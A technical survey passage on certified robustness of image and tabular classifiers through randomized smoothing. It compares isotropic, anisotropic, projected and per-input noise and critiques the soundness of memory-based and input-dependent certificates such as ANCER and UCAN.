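With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this bound is 2.24σ/√d, compared with a radius of 1.28σ/√d for Gaussian noise. At those probabilities, noise of this kind can improve on the Gaussian radius by at most about 75%.

Their theorem does not cover noise that differs by pixel. But the proof uses only the variance of the sum and the fact that its distribution is symmetric and continuous, so it also works for independent noise of unequal strength if we replace σ² with the average variance.

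Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including unequal and correlated noise, provided it is the same for every input. If the noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by a given margin, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. The proof repeatedly sets aside the pixel with the most noise and applies the same bound to the rest. Concentrating very strong noise in a few unimportant pixels therefore does not avoid the requirement.

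The theorem describes a rate of growth and gives little information about images of a particular size. For 8 brightness steps on ImageNet and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the explicit bound on total noise requires a standard deviation of only about 0.24 per pixel. Isotropic Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of 9.5, which would completely obscure pixel values between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues also allow the noise to vary with the input, so their result covers anisotropic noise and noise chosen for each input by a fixed rule. They require a smoothing method to certify a given radius for every base classifier that is confident enough, and to leave distant images distinguishable by at least one base classifier. If the required confidence is small enough relative to how distinguishable the images remain, the ℓ∞ radius is at most of order 1/√d. Isotropic Gaussian noise achieves this order.

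The result applies to certificates that use only the class probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention a method that can certify larger radii by collecting more information about the base classifier, but they say it is 100 times slower. They leave open whether a method that used more than the top two classes could do better.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives a related bound for ℓ2 attackers, taken from a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues. For any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, including Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix, the certified radius is below 5/√d times the length that the noise stays under with a probability of about p_A. If the noise per pixel stays the same as images get larger, its total length grows like √d, which cancels the 1/√d in the bound. For isotropic Gaussian noise,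 the bound therefore stays near 5σ on an image of any size. It does not prevent useful ℓ2 certificates, and it does not support the 2024 paper's inference that ℓ2 radii shrink as images get larger.

The ℓ∞ penalty depends on the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers any norm and divides the radius by a factor that depends on the norm. This factor grows like √d for ℓ∞ but stays bounded for ℓ2. A stretched ℓ2 norm has the same factor as the ordinary one, because rescaling the coordinates turns one into the other. The theorem therefore gives no dimension penalty when the allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, however elongated.

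## The case for taking the shape from the threat or the data

Judging a certified region by its volume assumes that every direction is equally worth covering. Judging it by its shortest axis is right only if the attacker can change an input equally far in every direction, which many attackers can't do. A third view is that one should first decide which changes can occur, or which directions carry no information about the class, and then shape the noise to match, using the same shape for all inputs.

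### Noise in the shape of the threat

Suppose a spam filter uses two features of an account. A spammer can change the first by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.8, and the possible combinations of changes fill an ellipse. With isotropic noise, the certified region is a disk, which must have radius 0.8 to cover that ellipse. At r = 1.28, this requires a standard deviation of 0.62 on both features. Noise shaped like the ellipse needs 0.62 on the second feature but only 0.16 on the first. This leaves the first feature almost undisturbed, which should make the filter more accurate.

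In general, let the attacker choose any δ with ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how much a change in each direction counts toward the limit ε. If we choose the covariance matrix Σ = s²(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹, the ellipsoid condition becomes

‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ s·r.

The certified region then has the same shape as the threat, and the certificate covers the whole threat if ε is at most s·r. If we measure inputs in the units Ωx, the threat is a ball and the noise is isotropic. This view therefore keeps the worst-case reasoning behind the shortest axis but applies it only to changes the attacker can make.

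A feature that the attacker cannot change needs no noise. We can treat it as a constant and certify changes to the other features. The certified region then has no extent in the fixed direction, but this does not weaken the guarantee against this attacker.

Fixing the shape in advance also keeps the certificate valid. The clean input and the altered one receive the same noise, as both proofs of the ellipsoid theorem require, so nobody has to store earlier regions or check them for conflicts. Prediction is as fast as with isotropic noise. The preset patterns and the learned noise map of Hong and colleagues share these advantages, although Hong and colleagues chose the learned map for volume or radius rather than for a particular threat. Smoothing over rotation angles instead of pixel values follows the same principle, because the noise covers only the transformations the attacker may apply.

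### Shapes for spam, malware and loan data

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, argue that uniform perturbation limits make little sense outside images. For example, in a set of German loan applications, credit amount and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, and an attack that changes each feature independently would break that relationship. Some features cannot change at all, such as a permission that a malicious phone app needs to function.

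They construct Ω in four ways.

| Shape | Source of Ω | Where it allows the largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Covariance matrix of the training data, or only of the class the attacker wants to imitate | Along patterns in which features vary together |
| Pearson | Correlation of each feature with the correct label | In features that predict the label best |
| Shapley | Each feature's average contribution to the network's output | In features the network relies on most |
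| Mask | Expert knowledge | Only in features the attack can reach |

ANCER usually puts weak noise on important pixels, whereas the Pearson and Shapley shapes put strong noise there. Erdemir and colleagues allow large changes in important features because an attacker wants to change them. Covering such a threat requires strong noise on the features the classifier most needs, so r is likely to fall.

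The case for the covariance shape is based on a theorem that, for Gaussian data, perturbations with a shorter stretched length have higher probability density and are therefore more plausible. But the density in the proof is that of the perturbation δ, not of the altered input x + δ. If x is unusual, a plausible perturbation can still produce an implausible input.

Most of the experiments by Erdemir and colleagues test adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs and gives no certificate. They used the shapes to limit the alterations and then attacked the trained networks. On Windows malware, with the largest alterations in training, the networks stopped 88.4% of attacks with uniform limits, 89.0% with the target-class covariance and 95.8% with the mask. The mask had an advantage because Erdemir and colleagues built it from the feature groups that the test attacks change.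 On the loan data, no shape gained more than 2.6 percentage points over uniform limits.

They tested certificates only on spam, using 31 numeric features of Twitter accounts. The next table gives the percentage of spam samples they certified with randomized smoothing. They trained the network in the last column on perturbations shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts.

| Shape of the noise | Trained on uniform changes | Trained on shaped changes |
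|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Pearson | 61.1 | 67.1 |
| Shapley | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| Covariance, all accounts | 65.7 | 85.3 |
| Covariance, legitimate accounts | 66.5 | 90.1 |

The rise from 51.0 to 66.5 down the middle column shows that the network is more stable under changes that follow the data than under changes of a similar average length in all directions. It doesn't show that shaped noise protects against more attacks, because each row certifies a different set of perturbations. Comparisons within a row are more direct because the threat is the same for both networks. Training on shaped changes helped in every row, even for isotropic noise, and it helped most where the noise had the same shape as the training changes.

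The theorem behind these certificates contains a mistake that makes the regions too small. Its formula uses quantiles of the chi distribution, which describes the length of a noise vector, where it should use Φ⁻¹(p_A). The worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary, so only the noise perpendicular to that boundary matters, and that noise is normally distributed. With 31 features and p_A = 0.9, the printed formula allows a stretched length of 0.93, while the correct limit is 1.28. The printed limit never exceeds the correct one, so the certificates remain valid.

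Erdemir and colleagues also certified the spam network without noise, using linear programming to bound the network's output over the whole threat set. For the uniformly trained network, the share of certified spam samples rose from 35% with a uniform limit to 77% with the Pearson shape and 80% with the covariance shape. These gains are hard to interpret. The paper reports an ε of 0.3 for all three shapes but scales the Pearson weights so that none exceeds 1. The Pearson set should then contain the entire uniform ball and be harder to certify, so the experiment probably used a different scaling from the one the paper describes. The covariance set, by contrast, may be easier to certify because it is smaller. When every feature has a variance of 1, the ellipsoid from the full training data can't have more volume than the ball with the same ε.

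### Do different inputs need different shapes?

A single shape works well only if the classifier is fragile in similar directions around most inputs. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, provide some evidence that this can happen. They certify a box around each input, with a separate limit for each pixel, and search for the box with the largest volume. Their method calculates bounds on each layer's output from the network's weights and uses no noise, so fitting the box to the input does not change the classifier.

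On MNIST, the box was only slightly larger than the best cube for an ordinary network, but much larger for a network trained to resist attacks. With three layers of 300 neurons, the geometric mean of the limits rose from 0.031 to 0.035 for the ordinary network and from 0.051 to 0.140 for the robust one. (Pixel values ran from −1 to 1.)

Liu and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare the shapes of the boxes for every pair of test images. The similarity is 1 when the limits of one box are an exact multiple of the other's. It averaged 0.977 for the ordinary network and 0.996 for the robust one, while random shapes would average about 0.75. The least similar pair scored 0.50 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for the robust one. Liu and colleagues suggest using the common shape as a starting point for new inputs.

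MNIST favors a shared noise shape because every digit sits in the middle of a plain background. On more varied photographs, Hong and colleagues got only moderate gains from shared noise, and Eiras and colleagues got poor results when they averaged ANCER's noise to produce a shared shape. A shared shape therefore seems to suit data in which each feature plays the same role in every input, such as loan applications.

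In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, Tecot also studied smoothing with non-uniform noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* cites the thesis, Liu and colleagues, and ANCER as earlier work that compares certified regions by volume.

### A separate shape for each output

Some networks produce many outputs at once, such as a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belongs to. The best noise for labeling the top left corner may be wrong for the bottom right, so Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, give each output, or each group of outputs, its own anisotropic noise.

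One segmentation method divides the image into a grid and labels each cell separately. To label a cell, it adds weak noise to that cell and stronger noise to cells farther away. It runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common label for each pixel in the cell, discarding the labels elsewhere. It then combines the labeled cells into one image. The noise depends on the cell's position, not on the image's content, so the ellipsoid theorem applies to each label.

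The attacker has to attack all the labels with the same altered image, and localized smoothing takes advantage of this. Suppose there are two labels and two pixels. The first label uses noise of 0.25 on the first pixel and 1 on the second, the second label uses the reverse, and r = 1.28 for both. A change of length 0.32 in the first pixel can leave the first label's ellipse, and the same change in the second pixel can leave the second label's. But the shortest change that leaves both ellipses alters both pixels and has length 0.44. An attacker limited to 0.40 might change either label but not both, so at least one is sure to stay the same, even though checking each label separately would certify neither.

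Isotropic noise offers no such gain. Its certified region is a ball, and whether a perturbation falls outside a ball depends only on the perturbation's length. Any perturbation longer than both radii falls outside both balls.

Schuchardt and colleagues compute the guaranteed number of surviving labels as an optimization problem. Let b_d be the attacker's squared change in input value d, and let σ_{n,d} be the standard deviation of the noise there when the network produces label n. The attacker's limit is b₁ + … + b_D ≤ ε², where D is the number of input values. Label n can change only if

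b₁/σ²_{n,1} + … + b_D/σ²_{n,D} ≥ r_n²,

where r_n is the gap for that label. The program finds the division of ε² that leaves the fewest labels certain to survive. Grouping input values and labels by grid cell keeps the problem small even for large images. A further simplification makes it faster still and can only lower the guaranteed number.

They tested this on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, with a 3 × 5 grid. With isotropic noise of σ = 0.1, the overlap score between predicted and true objects was 46.3% and the average certified radius was 0.24. Localized noise, with σ ranging from 0.09 in the cell itself to 0.2 far away, raised the score by 6.1 percentage points and the radius to 0.25. In another comparison, the joint calculation certified radii up to 1.15, while checking labels separately certified nothing beyond 0.45.

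Most of that advantage disappears when both methods use the same number of noisy images. A 3 × 5 grid needs 15 kinds of noise, so localized smoothing runs the network on 15 times as many noisy images as isotropic smoothing. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave isotropic smoothing the same total, it usually did at least as well, and localized smoothing stayed ahead only among some of the more accurate models. They conclude that the network relies on nearby pixels enough to benefit from localized noise, but not enough to make up for having fewer samples per cell.

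The method worked better on Citeseer, a network of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to classify each paper. The noise here deletes or adds yes-or-no attributes instead of adding numbers. Schuchardt and colleagues divided the papers into 5 clusters and changed fewer attributes in the clusters most relevant to the paper being classified. When both methods used 500,000 samples in total, localized smoothing certified larger changes with higher accuracy, in some cases by more than 7 percentage points. The graph network is designed to draw mainly on closely connected papers, so the assumption behind the noise fits it better than it fits the segmentation network.

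### Removing directions instead of adding noise

Projected smoothing takes its shape from the images, keeping only their leading principal components. It assumes that directions in which images hardly vary carry no useful information about the class.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* describes the following procedure.

1. Find the principal components of a random subset of the training images, and keep the first p of them as the columns of a matrix U.
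2. Reduce each input x to the p numbers Uᵀx.
3. Add isotropic noise to these p numbers and use U to convert each noisy copy back into an image.
4. Run the base classifier on these images and return the most common class.

If an attacker adds δ to the image, the reduced input changes by Uᵀδ. The ball certificate applies to the p numbers as it would to any other input. If it gives a radius R there, the answer stays the same for every δ with

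‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder. For a two-pixel image with p = 1 and the first pixel as the retained direction, it is a vertical strip that extends R to the left and right and has no end above or below. The ellipsoid formula gives the same region in the limit where the noise in the discarded directions becomes infinitely strong, but the projection produces it without any such noise.

The cylinder also does well when judged by its shortest axis. Projecting a perturbation never makes it longer, so the cylinder contains every δ of length R or less. The certified radius in the full pixel space is therefore R, and the cylinder certifies some longer perturbations too. Since U is the same for every input, the certificate needs no correction.

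### The volume of a cylinder

An endless cylinder has infinite volume, so the paper measures only the part inside the cube of valid images. The cube has sides of length 1, and its center is an image whose pixels are all mid-gray. No simple formula gives the exact volume of the cylinder inside the cube, but the paper proves a lower bound.

The proof builds a smaller region that certainly fits inside both the cylinder and the cube. Through x runs a flat set of images that differ from x only in the discarded directions. A theorem that Vaaler proved in 1979 states that any flat slice through the center of a cube with sides of length 1 has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimensions. The slice through x usually misses the center. The paper therefore finds the image in the slice whose most extreme pixel is closest to mid-gray, and calls that pixel's distance from mid-gray t.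 A cube with sides of length 1 − 2t fits around this image without leaving the original cube. Shortening its sides by another 2R leaves room for a p-dimensional ball of radius R in the retained directions. Multiplying the volumes of the ball and the slice gives

volume ≥ V_p · Rᵖ · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − p),

where d is the number of pixel values and V_p is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius 1.

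Increasing R makes the ball bigger but the slice smaller, so the bound eventually falls. Any smaller radius is also certified, and the paper uses the smaller of R and p(1 − 2t)/(2d).

This second limit is very low in practice. It is 0.015 for a CIFAR-10 image with t = 0.4 and p = 450. Once R exceeds the limit, the bound depends only on the image and the retained directions, not on the classifier's confidence, so a certified radius of 0.02 would give the same volume as a radius of 0.5. The formula reproduces the paper's median volumes if t is about 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

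Finding t requires solving a linear program for each image, which took an average of 16 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 on SVHN, and needed too much memory on ImageNet. These time and memory demands limit only the comparison of volumes, because checking whether a perturbation lies in the cylinder takes one multiplication by Uᵀ.

The next table compares methods on 500 test images. Each volume is the median over correctly classified images, given as a power of ten, so −3175 means 10⁻³¹⁷⁵.

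| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy (%) | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8 | −3175 | 91.4 | −1578 |
| Isotropic Gaussian noise | 87.8 | −4377 | 92.6 | −4280 |
| ANCER, without memory | 87.4 | −3881 | 91.2 | −4031 |
| ℓ1 balls | 83.8 | −9573 | 93.0 | −9573 |
| ℓ∞ balls | 85.4 | −6102 | 92.6 | −6171 |

The ANCER row is the generous version described earlier, and it differs from the first row by the 706 and 2,453 orders of magnitude already given. At small volumes, ANCER had the higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

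### Attacks along the discarded directions

A large volume in the discarded directions has practical value only if other classifiers are vulnerable there. The paper tested this with a standard gradient attack, modified to change images only in low-variance directions. These were the directions left over after removing the components that explain 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. The target network was trained on noisy images but did not use smoothing.

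The restricted attack succeeded about as often as the unrestricted attack when it could change each pixel by roughly four times as much. Random noise of the same size fooled the network far less often. A person could easily recognize the pictures even after changes of up to 32 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 7, far more than the radius of any ball that ordinary smoothing certifies on CIFAR-10. The cylinder covers any such change that lies in the discarded directions.

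The factor of four also shows that the network is more vulnerable in other directions than in these. An attacker free to choose would do better with the retained directions, where projected smoothing offers no special protection. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* also compared smoothed classifiers under attack in a second experiment. In the table, "low-variance only" means that the attack could change the image only in the low-variance directions, and "plus 1.0" means that it could also add a change of ℓ2 length up to 1.0 in the high-variance directions. Accuracies are percentages on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

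| Perturbation size | Ordinary, low-variance only | Projected, low-variance only | Ordinary, plus 1.0 | Projected, plus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 76 | 79 | 34 | 35 |
| 16/255 | 71 | 79 | 28 | 35 |
| 32/255 | 59 | 79 | 20 | 35 |

The projected classifier's accuracy does not change down either column, as the theory predicts. Ordinary smoothing already resists the smallest low-variance attacks well, and projection adds only 3 points of accuracy there, compared with 20 points for the largest. But a change of length 1.0 in the high-variance directions lowers the projected classifier's accuracy from 79% to 35%. These attacks are more damaging than the low-variance ones, and projection leaves them almost as effective as before.

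### Two opposite readings of the same covariance

Projected smoothing and the covariance shape of Erdemir and colleagues both use the directions in which the data vary, but they shape the certified region in opposite ways. The covariance shape makes the region long in the directions where the data vary most and short where they vary least, while projected smoothing makes it unbounded where they vary least.

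The two sides differ because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Erdemir and colleagues consider attackers who must keep an input plausible. A change in a low-variance direction breaks the usual relationships between features, so they expect such changes to be rare. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, which adds noise only in the directions spanned by similar training images, makes a comparable assumption about photographs of faces. But an attacker who can edit every pixel has no reason to preserve the patterns in natural images, and the restricted attack shows that breaking them can work. A region that is thin in low-variance directions is the wrong shape for that attacker, though it may suit a loan applicant who has to submit a believable form.

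### What the discarded directions may contain

Projected smoothing lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN, compared with isotropic noise. The drop was this small partly because each network was trained for another 20 rounds on projected images. Keeping too few components blurs the images, and keeping too many reduces the volume. The paper recommends setting p, the number of components kept, high enough to explain 95% to 99% of the variance. It used 450 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at small volumes was similar for any p of 300 or more. Even 1,500 random directions generally gave worse certificates than 450 principal components.

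Variance measures how much images differ, though, not whether the differences matter. Suppose the parts on a production line look alike except that some have a hairline crack. Lighting and position account for nearly all the variance, and the crack for almost none. Principal component analysis could discard the crack, and the classifier would then give cracked and intact parts the same answer. The certificate would be valid, but it would guarantee that the classifier misses the crack.

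The small loss of accuracy suggests that this is not a serious problem for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or for house numbers, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on fine detail. Average accuracy can also hide the damage when the affected class is rare, as defects usually are. Anyone using the method for such a task would need to check accuracy for each class before treating the discarded directions as harmless.

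## Does the ellipsoid hold for the classifier that is deployed?

The ellipsoid theorem requires the same noise distribution at x and x + δ. A system with a fixed noise shape meets this requirement, but one with per-input noise chooses a new distribution when it receives x + δ. For per-input noise, the theorem therefore covers only the frozen classifier, which uses x's noise distribution for every input, and not the deployed classifier, which chooses a distribution for each input it receives.

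Suppose the system picks σ = 0.5 for a picture of a panda, and f returns "panda" for 90% of the noisy copies, so the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker then changes the picture by a length of 0.1. If σ stayed at 0.5, f would still return "panda" for at least 86% of the copies. But the system may now pick σ = 1, and the certificate only covers σ = 0.5, so f could return "gibbon" for most of the new copies.

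### How fast the noise may change

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calculated how much isotropic noise may differ between two inputs before no certificate can connect them. With p_A = 0.999, σ at the altered image must be at least 0.953 times σ at the clean one on CIFAR-10, and at least 0.994 times on ImageNet. The limits are this tight because the images have so many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 nearly always has a length within 1 of 27.7, while noise with σ = 0.47 has a length of about 26. A worst-case f returns the right class only when the noise is long, so it can be right 99.9% of the time with the first σ and wrong most of the time with the second, even on the same image. The same limit applies to an ellipsoid whose standard deviations all shrink by one factor, because rescaling the coordinates makes the noise isotropic. The paper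 also presents a sound classifier whose σ changes by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. In a comparison by Hong and colleagues, it certified 18% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, compared with 22% for fixed noise.

### Storing earlier regions

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that existing certificates do not directly cover their per-input classifier, and they propose memory-based certification as a remedy. Eiras and colleagues adapted this method to ellipsoids. The system stores each certified input with its class and region. Once it has a class and an ellipsoid for a new input, it goes through the stored entries with a different class.

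1. If the new input lies inside the stored region, abstain and stop.
2. Otherwise, enclose each of the two regions in a ball. If the balls do not overlap, the regions cannot overlap either, so go on to the next entry.
3. If the balls overlap, test the ellipsoids themselves.
4. If the ellipsoids overlap, replace the new one with a ball that lies inside it and outside the stored region.
5. After the last entry, store the new input with its class and what remains of its region.

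For the test in step 3, let dᵢ be the difference between the two inputs in pixel i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the semi-axes of the stored and the new ellipsoid. For a weight t between 0 and 1, define

K(t) = 1 − Σ t(1 − t)dᵢ² / (t·bᵢ² + (1 − t)·aᵢ²).

A point lies in an ellipsoid if its squared stretched distance from the center is at most 1. A point in both ellipsoids satisfies both inequalities, so it also satisfies any weighted average of them. For each weight t, the average describes a third ellipsoid, and K(t) is the limit on the squared stretched distance from its center. If K(t) is negative for some t, no point satisfies the average, so the two ellipsoids do not overlap. K is convex, so its graph has a single valley and a simple search finds the lowest value.

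In this example, the stored ellipse and the new one are both upright, with semi-axes of 0.32 across and 1.28 up, and they sit side by side with their centers 1 apart. The enclosing disks overlap, so step 2 is inconclusive. But K(½) is −1.44, so the ellipses are separate. If we turn the new ellipse on its side to point toward the stored one, the minimum of K is 0.61, so the two overlap.

Step 4 then finds the closest point of the stored ellipse, which is 0.68 from the new input. The replacement region must also fit inside the new ellipse, whose shortest semi-axis is 0.32, so it becomes a disk of radius 0.32. Eiras and colleagues use a ball because the largest ellipsoid that fits is hard to find. The certified radius stays the same, but the proxy radius halves from 0.64 to 0.32, so a single overlap can remove everything an input gained from shaped noise.

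The 2021 version of their paper contains two slips in this step. The printed formula uses the smallest entry of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid instead of the shortest semi-axis. In the example, this gives a radius of 0.61, and the disk would stick out of the certified ellipse.

The other slip is in the printed rule for the diamond-shaped regions of uniform noise. The rule finds the closest point of the stored diamond by straight-line distance, then uses the ℓ1 distance to that point as the new radius, but another point of the diamond may be closer in ℓ1. Suppose the stored diamond reaches 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the new input is 1 away from its center along both axes. The rule allows a radius of up to 1.18, although the diamond's tip is only 1 away in ℓ1. Eiras and colleagues report that their approximation did not affect the results.

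In their experiments, they saw few overlaps between the regions of test images, and no image fell inside a conflicting region. They counted every overlap as an abstention when comparing with other methods. But the test images were ordinary ones, which tend to lie far apart, while an attacker deliberately submits an input close to another one.

Step 1 also weakens the guarantee, because a later input inside a stored region gets either the stored class or no answer. An attacker may therefore be able to force refusals well within the certified radius. Returning the stored class instead would fix this with almost no extra computation. Stored regions with different classes never overlap, so there is only one class to return.

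### The test for rotated ellipsoids

RANCER goes through the same steps, but its ellipsoids can point in any direction. Rumezhak and colleagues therefore use the general form of the overlap test,

K(t) = 1 − dᵀ(Q₁⁻¹/t + Q₂⁻¹/(1 − t))⁻¹d,

where d is the difference between the two inputs, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the matrices that define the stored and the new ellipsoid. With diagonal matrices, this reduces to the sum above, with one division per pixel. With rotated ellipsoids, evaluating K directly at a single t means solving 3,072 equations for a CIFAR-10 image, and the search tries several values of t for every stored entry that passes the ball test.

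Shrinking a region is easier because it involves only the shape of the stored ellipsoid. We can therefore express the distance in that ellipsoid's axes, which makes the calculation a simple sum again.

### Growing memory and the order of queries

Each entry in ANCER's memory contains the image and one semi-axis for each pixel value. For ImageNet, that is about 1.2 megabytes at four bytes per number. After a million queries, the memory would hold 1.2 terabytes, and the system would have to search it before answering the next query.

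Eiras and colleagues suggest speeding up the search with k-d trees, a data structure that finds nearby points without checking every entry. In thousands of dimensions, however, k-d trees usually lose most of their advantage. Eiras and colleagues also suggest clearing the memory whenever the operator updates the model, which happens regularly.

Clearing the memory invalidates every earlier certificate. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* raises this objection to a related method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into regions of constant noise as inputs arrive. In the paper's example, a camera recognizes faces at the entrance of a high-security building. After a restart, an attacker could exploit predictions from the previous session, so the operator would have to keep the same classifier running for as long as the camera is in use.

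The paper also objects that the classifier depends on the order in which inputs arrive, which gives attackers another way to exploit it. Suppose someone submits a picture that ANCER labels "gibbon" with a certified radius of 0.6. If a panda picture at a distance of 0.5 arrives the next day, the system gives no answer, although it would have classified the panda correctly before the gibbon picture arrived. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the effect and call it almost negligible in their results, but they didn't test images arranged to cause conflicts.

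### When the altered image comes first

In many attacks, the system receives only the altered image. If the memory holds no region near that image, ANCER chooses noise for it, returns the class predicted under that noise, and stores a region around it. The clean image's certificate cannot help because the system never computed it.

If the clean image arrives later, the memory keeps the earlier answer even when that answer was wrong. The classifier gives no answer for a clean panda inside the stored "gibbon" region. It may assign the right class to a panda just outside that region, but with a smaller certified region.

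With fixed noise, the order in which inputs are submitted makes no difference. If the clean panda has a certified radius of 0.5, every altered version within that distance is classified as "panda", even if nobody submits the clean picture. Memory-based certification guarantees only that two inputs in the same stored region never get different classes during one session.

Certified accuracy therefore means something different for ANCER than for fixed noise. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, fixed noise certified 51% of test images at radius 0.5. An attacker limited to changes of that length cannot make the smoothed classifier misclassify any of those images. ANCER certified 77%, but those images are protected from misclassification only if the system has already certified the clean versions when the attack begins, and even then the attacker may cause abstentions.

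An operator with a list of clean reference images could load them in advance, which would protect against small changes to those exact files. A new photograph of the same person or object would usually be much farther than 0.5 from the reference, so it would need its own certificate.

### UCAN's argument against a memory

Hong and colleagues argue that per-input noise can be sound without memory. They agree that a guarantee may fail if the noise changes with the perturbation, and they call the memory in ANCER and RANCER the "price paid for soundness". They write that the noise in UCAN depends only on the clean input.

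Two small networks, trained together with the classifier, generate this noise. The first turns the image x into an offset μ(x), and the second turns x + μ(x) into the standard deviations σ(x). UCAN then keeps both outputs fixed while it certifies x. Certifying an ImageNet image took 27.4 seconds with this noise, compared with 27.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

Their soundness theorem allows any μ and σ that are functions of x alone. It concludes that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at x + δ whenever

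‖δ/σ(x)‖ₚ ≤ R,

where the division is pixel by pixel and R is the radius for isotropic noise with the same class probabilities. The proof is the change of units described earlier. (The printed version leaves out a constant shift that the proof of the general theorem includes, but this is easy to repair.)

Hong and colleagues add that every certificate is specific to one clean input, x. Even with isotropic noise, the class probabilities at x determine the radius. In their view, choosing the noise based on x as well only extends this dependence. They describe the region as a conceptual guarantee around x, which they contrast with "actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs".

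### UCAN's results

On CIFAR-10, UCAN certified 65% of test images at radius 2.25, while the best earlier method in the comparison, by Wang and colleagues, certified 23%. On MNIST at the same radius, UCAN certified 97% and the best baseline certified 40%. On ImageNet at radius 3.5, UCAN certified 38% and the best baseline certified 19%.

Hong and colleagues' comparison understates ANCER's performance on CIFAR-10. The figures they list match ANCER's results on networks trained with MACER, but ANCER did better on networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. The next table shows both sets of figures as percentages at each certified radius.

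| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed isotropic noise | 83 | 61 | 43 | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| ANCER, MACER training (listed) | 84 | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 |
| ANCER, Cohen training | 86 | 85 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 |
| UCAN | 85 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 73 | 68 |

With the better figures, ANCER is slightly ahead of UCAN at radius 0.25, where Hong and colleagues report a gain of 2.5% over the best baseline. UCAN still leads by a large margin at radius 1.0 and above. Their table has no ANCER entry for radius 1.25, and the 31% they give for it in the text is ANCER's result at radius 1.5 with Cohen training. UCAN also used a ResNet-110, while ANCER used a much smaller ResNet-18.

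A bigger problem is that the rows describe different guarantees. The figures for fixed noise apply to a classifier that someone could deploy, ANCER's apply to a classifier with a memory, and UCAN's apply to 10,000 frozen classifiers, one for each test image.

### The missing clean input

The theorem is correct for the frozen classifier. But running that classifier on an altered image x + δ requires μ(x) and σ(x), and the defender has only x + δ. A defender who could recover x would classify x directly. A trusted sender could transmit μ(x) and σ(x) with the image, but these two maps contain twice as many numbers as the image, so it would be easier to send a clean copy.

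UCAN's prediction procedure does not solve this. It first generates the noise, and in the per-input version the generator networks compute μ and σ from whatever image they receive. Given an altered image x + δ, they produce μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ), which the theorem does not cover.

The frozen guarantee is useful when the defender knows the reference input in advance. For example, an operator could certify one view of a fixed scene and reuse that view's noise for all later frames. The certificate would then hold for the deployed classifier, but the noise might be poorly suited to other scenes.

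### Large frozen radii without robustness

The following construction shows how far apart the frozen and deployed classifiers can be. Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, and h is an ordinary network without any protection. It classifies 95% of clean CIFAR-10-sized pictures correctly, but an invisible change can fool it. Choose a black picture as the stock image for cats and a white one for dogs. Let s(h(x)) be the stock image for the class that h returns, and set the offset to

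μ(x) = s(h(x)) − x.

Every noisy copy is then x + μ(x) + ε = s(h(x)) + ε, which is the stock image plus noise and depends on x only through h(x). Let the noise ε have standard deviation 1 in every pixel, and let the base classifier f return "cat" if the average brightness of a copy is below one half and "dog" otherwise.

When h returns "cat", f receives noisy black pictures. Averaging over a picture's 3,072 values reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.018, so f practically never makes a mistake. All 100,000 noisy copies agree, which gives a certified radius of 3.8, the largest that this number of samples allows. The exact probability would give a radius of 27.7, the length of a perturbation that changes every value by half the brightness range. Certified accuracy is 95% at every radius up to 3.8, compared with UCAN's 65% at 2.25.

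The construction meets every condition of the soundness theorem because μ depends only on x and σ is constant. It also stays within the limit of UCAN's standard setting, which keeps the outputs of both generator networks between −1 and 1.

If the attacker adds a change of length 0.1 that makes h return "dog", the offset switches to the white picture, and f returns "dog" for practically every copy. The deployed classifier's answer changes to "dog", also with a certified radius of 3.8. The original and altered pictures are only 0.1 apart and get different classes, yet each lies well inside the other's certified region.

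The frozen radius is so large because the frozen classifier is almost constant. For a cat picture x, it adds the fixed offset "black minus x" to every input. It can return "dog" only for a picture whose average brightness is higher than x's by about half the full range. It therefore labels nearly every picture a cat, including most pictures of dogs.

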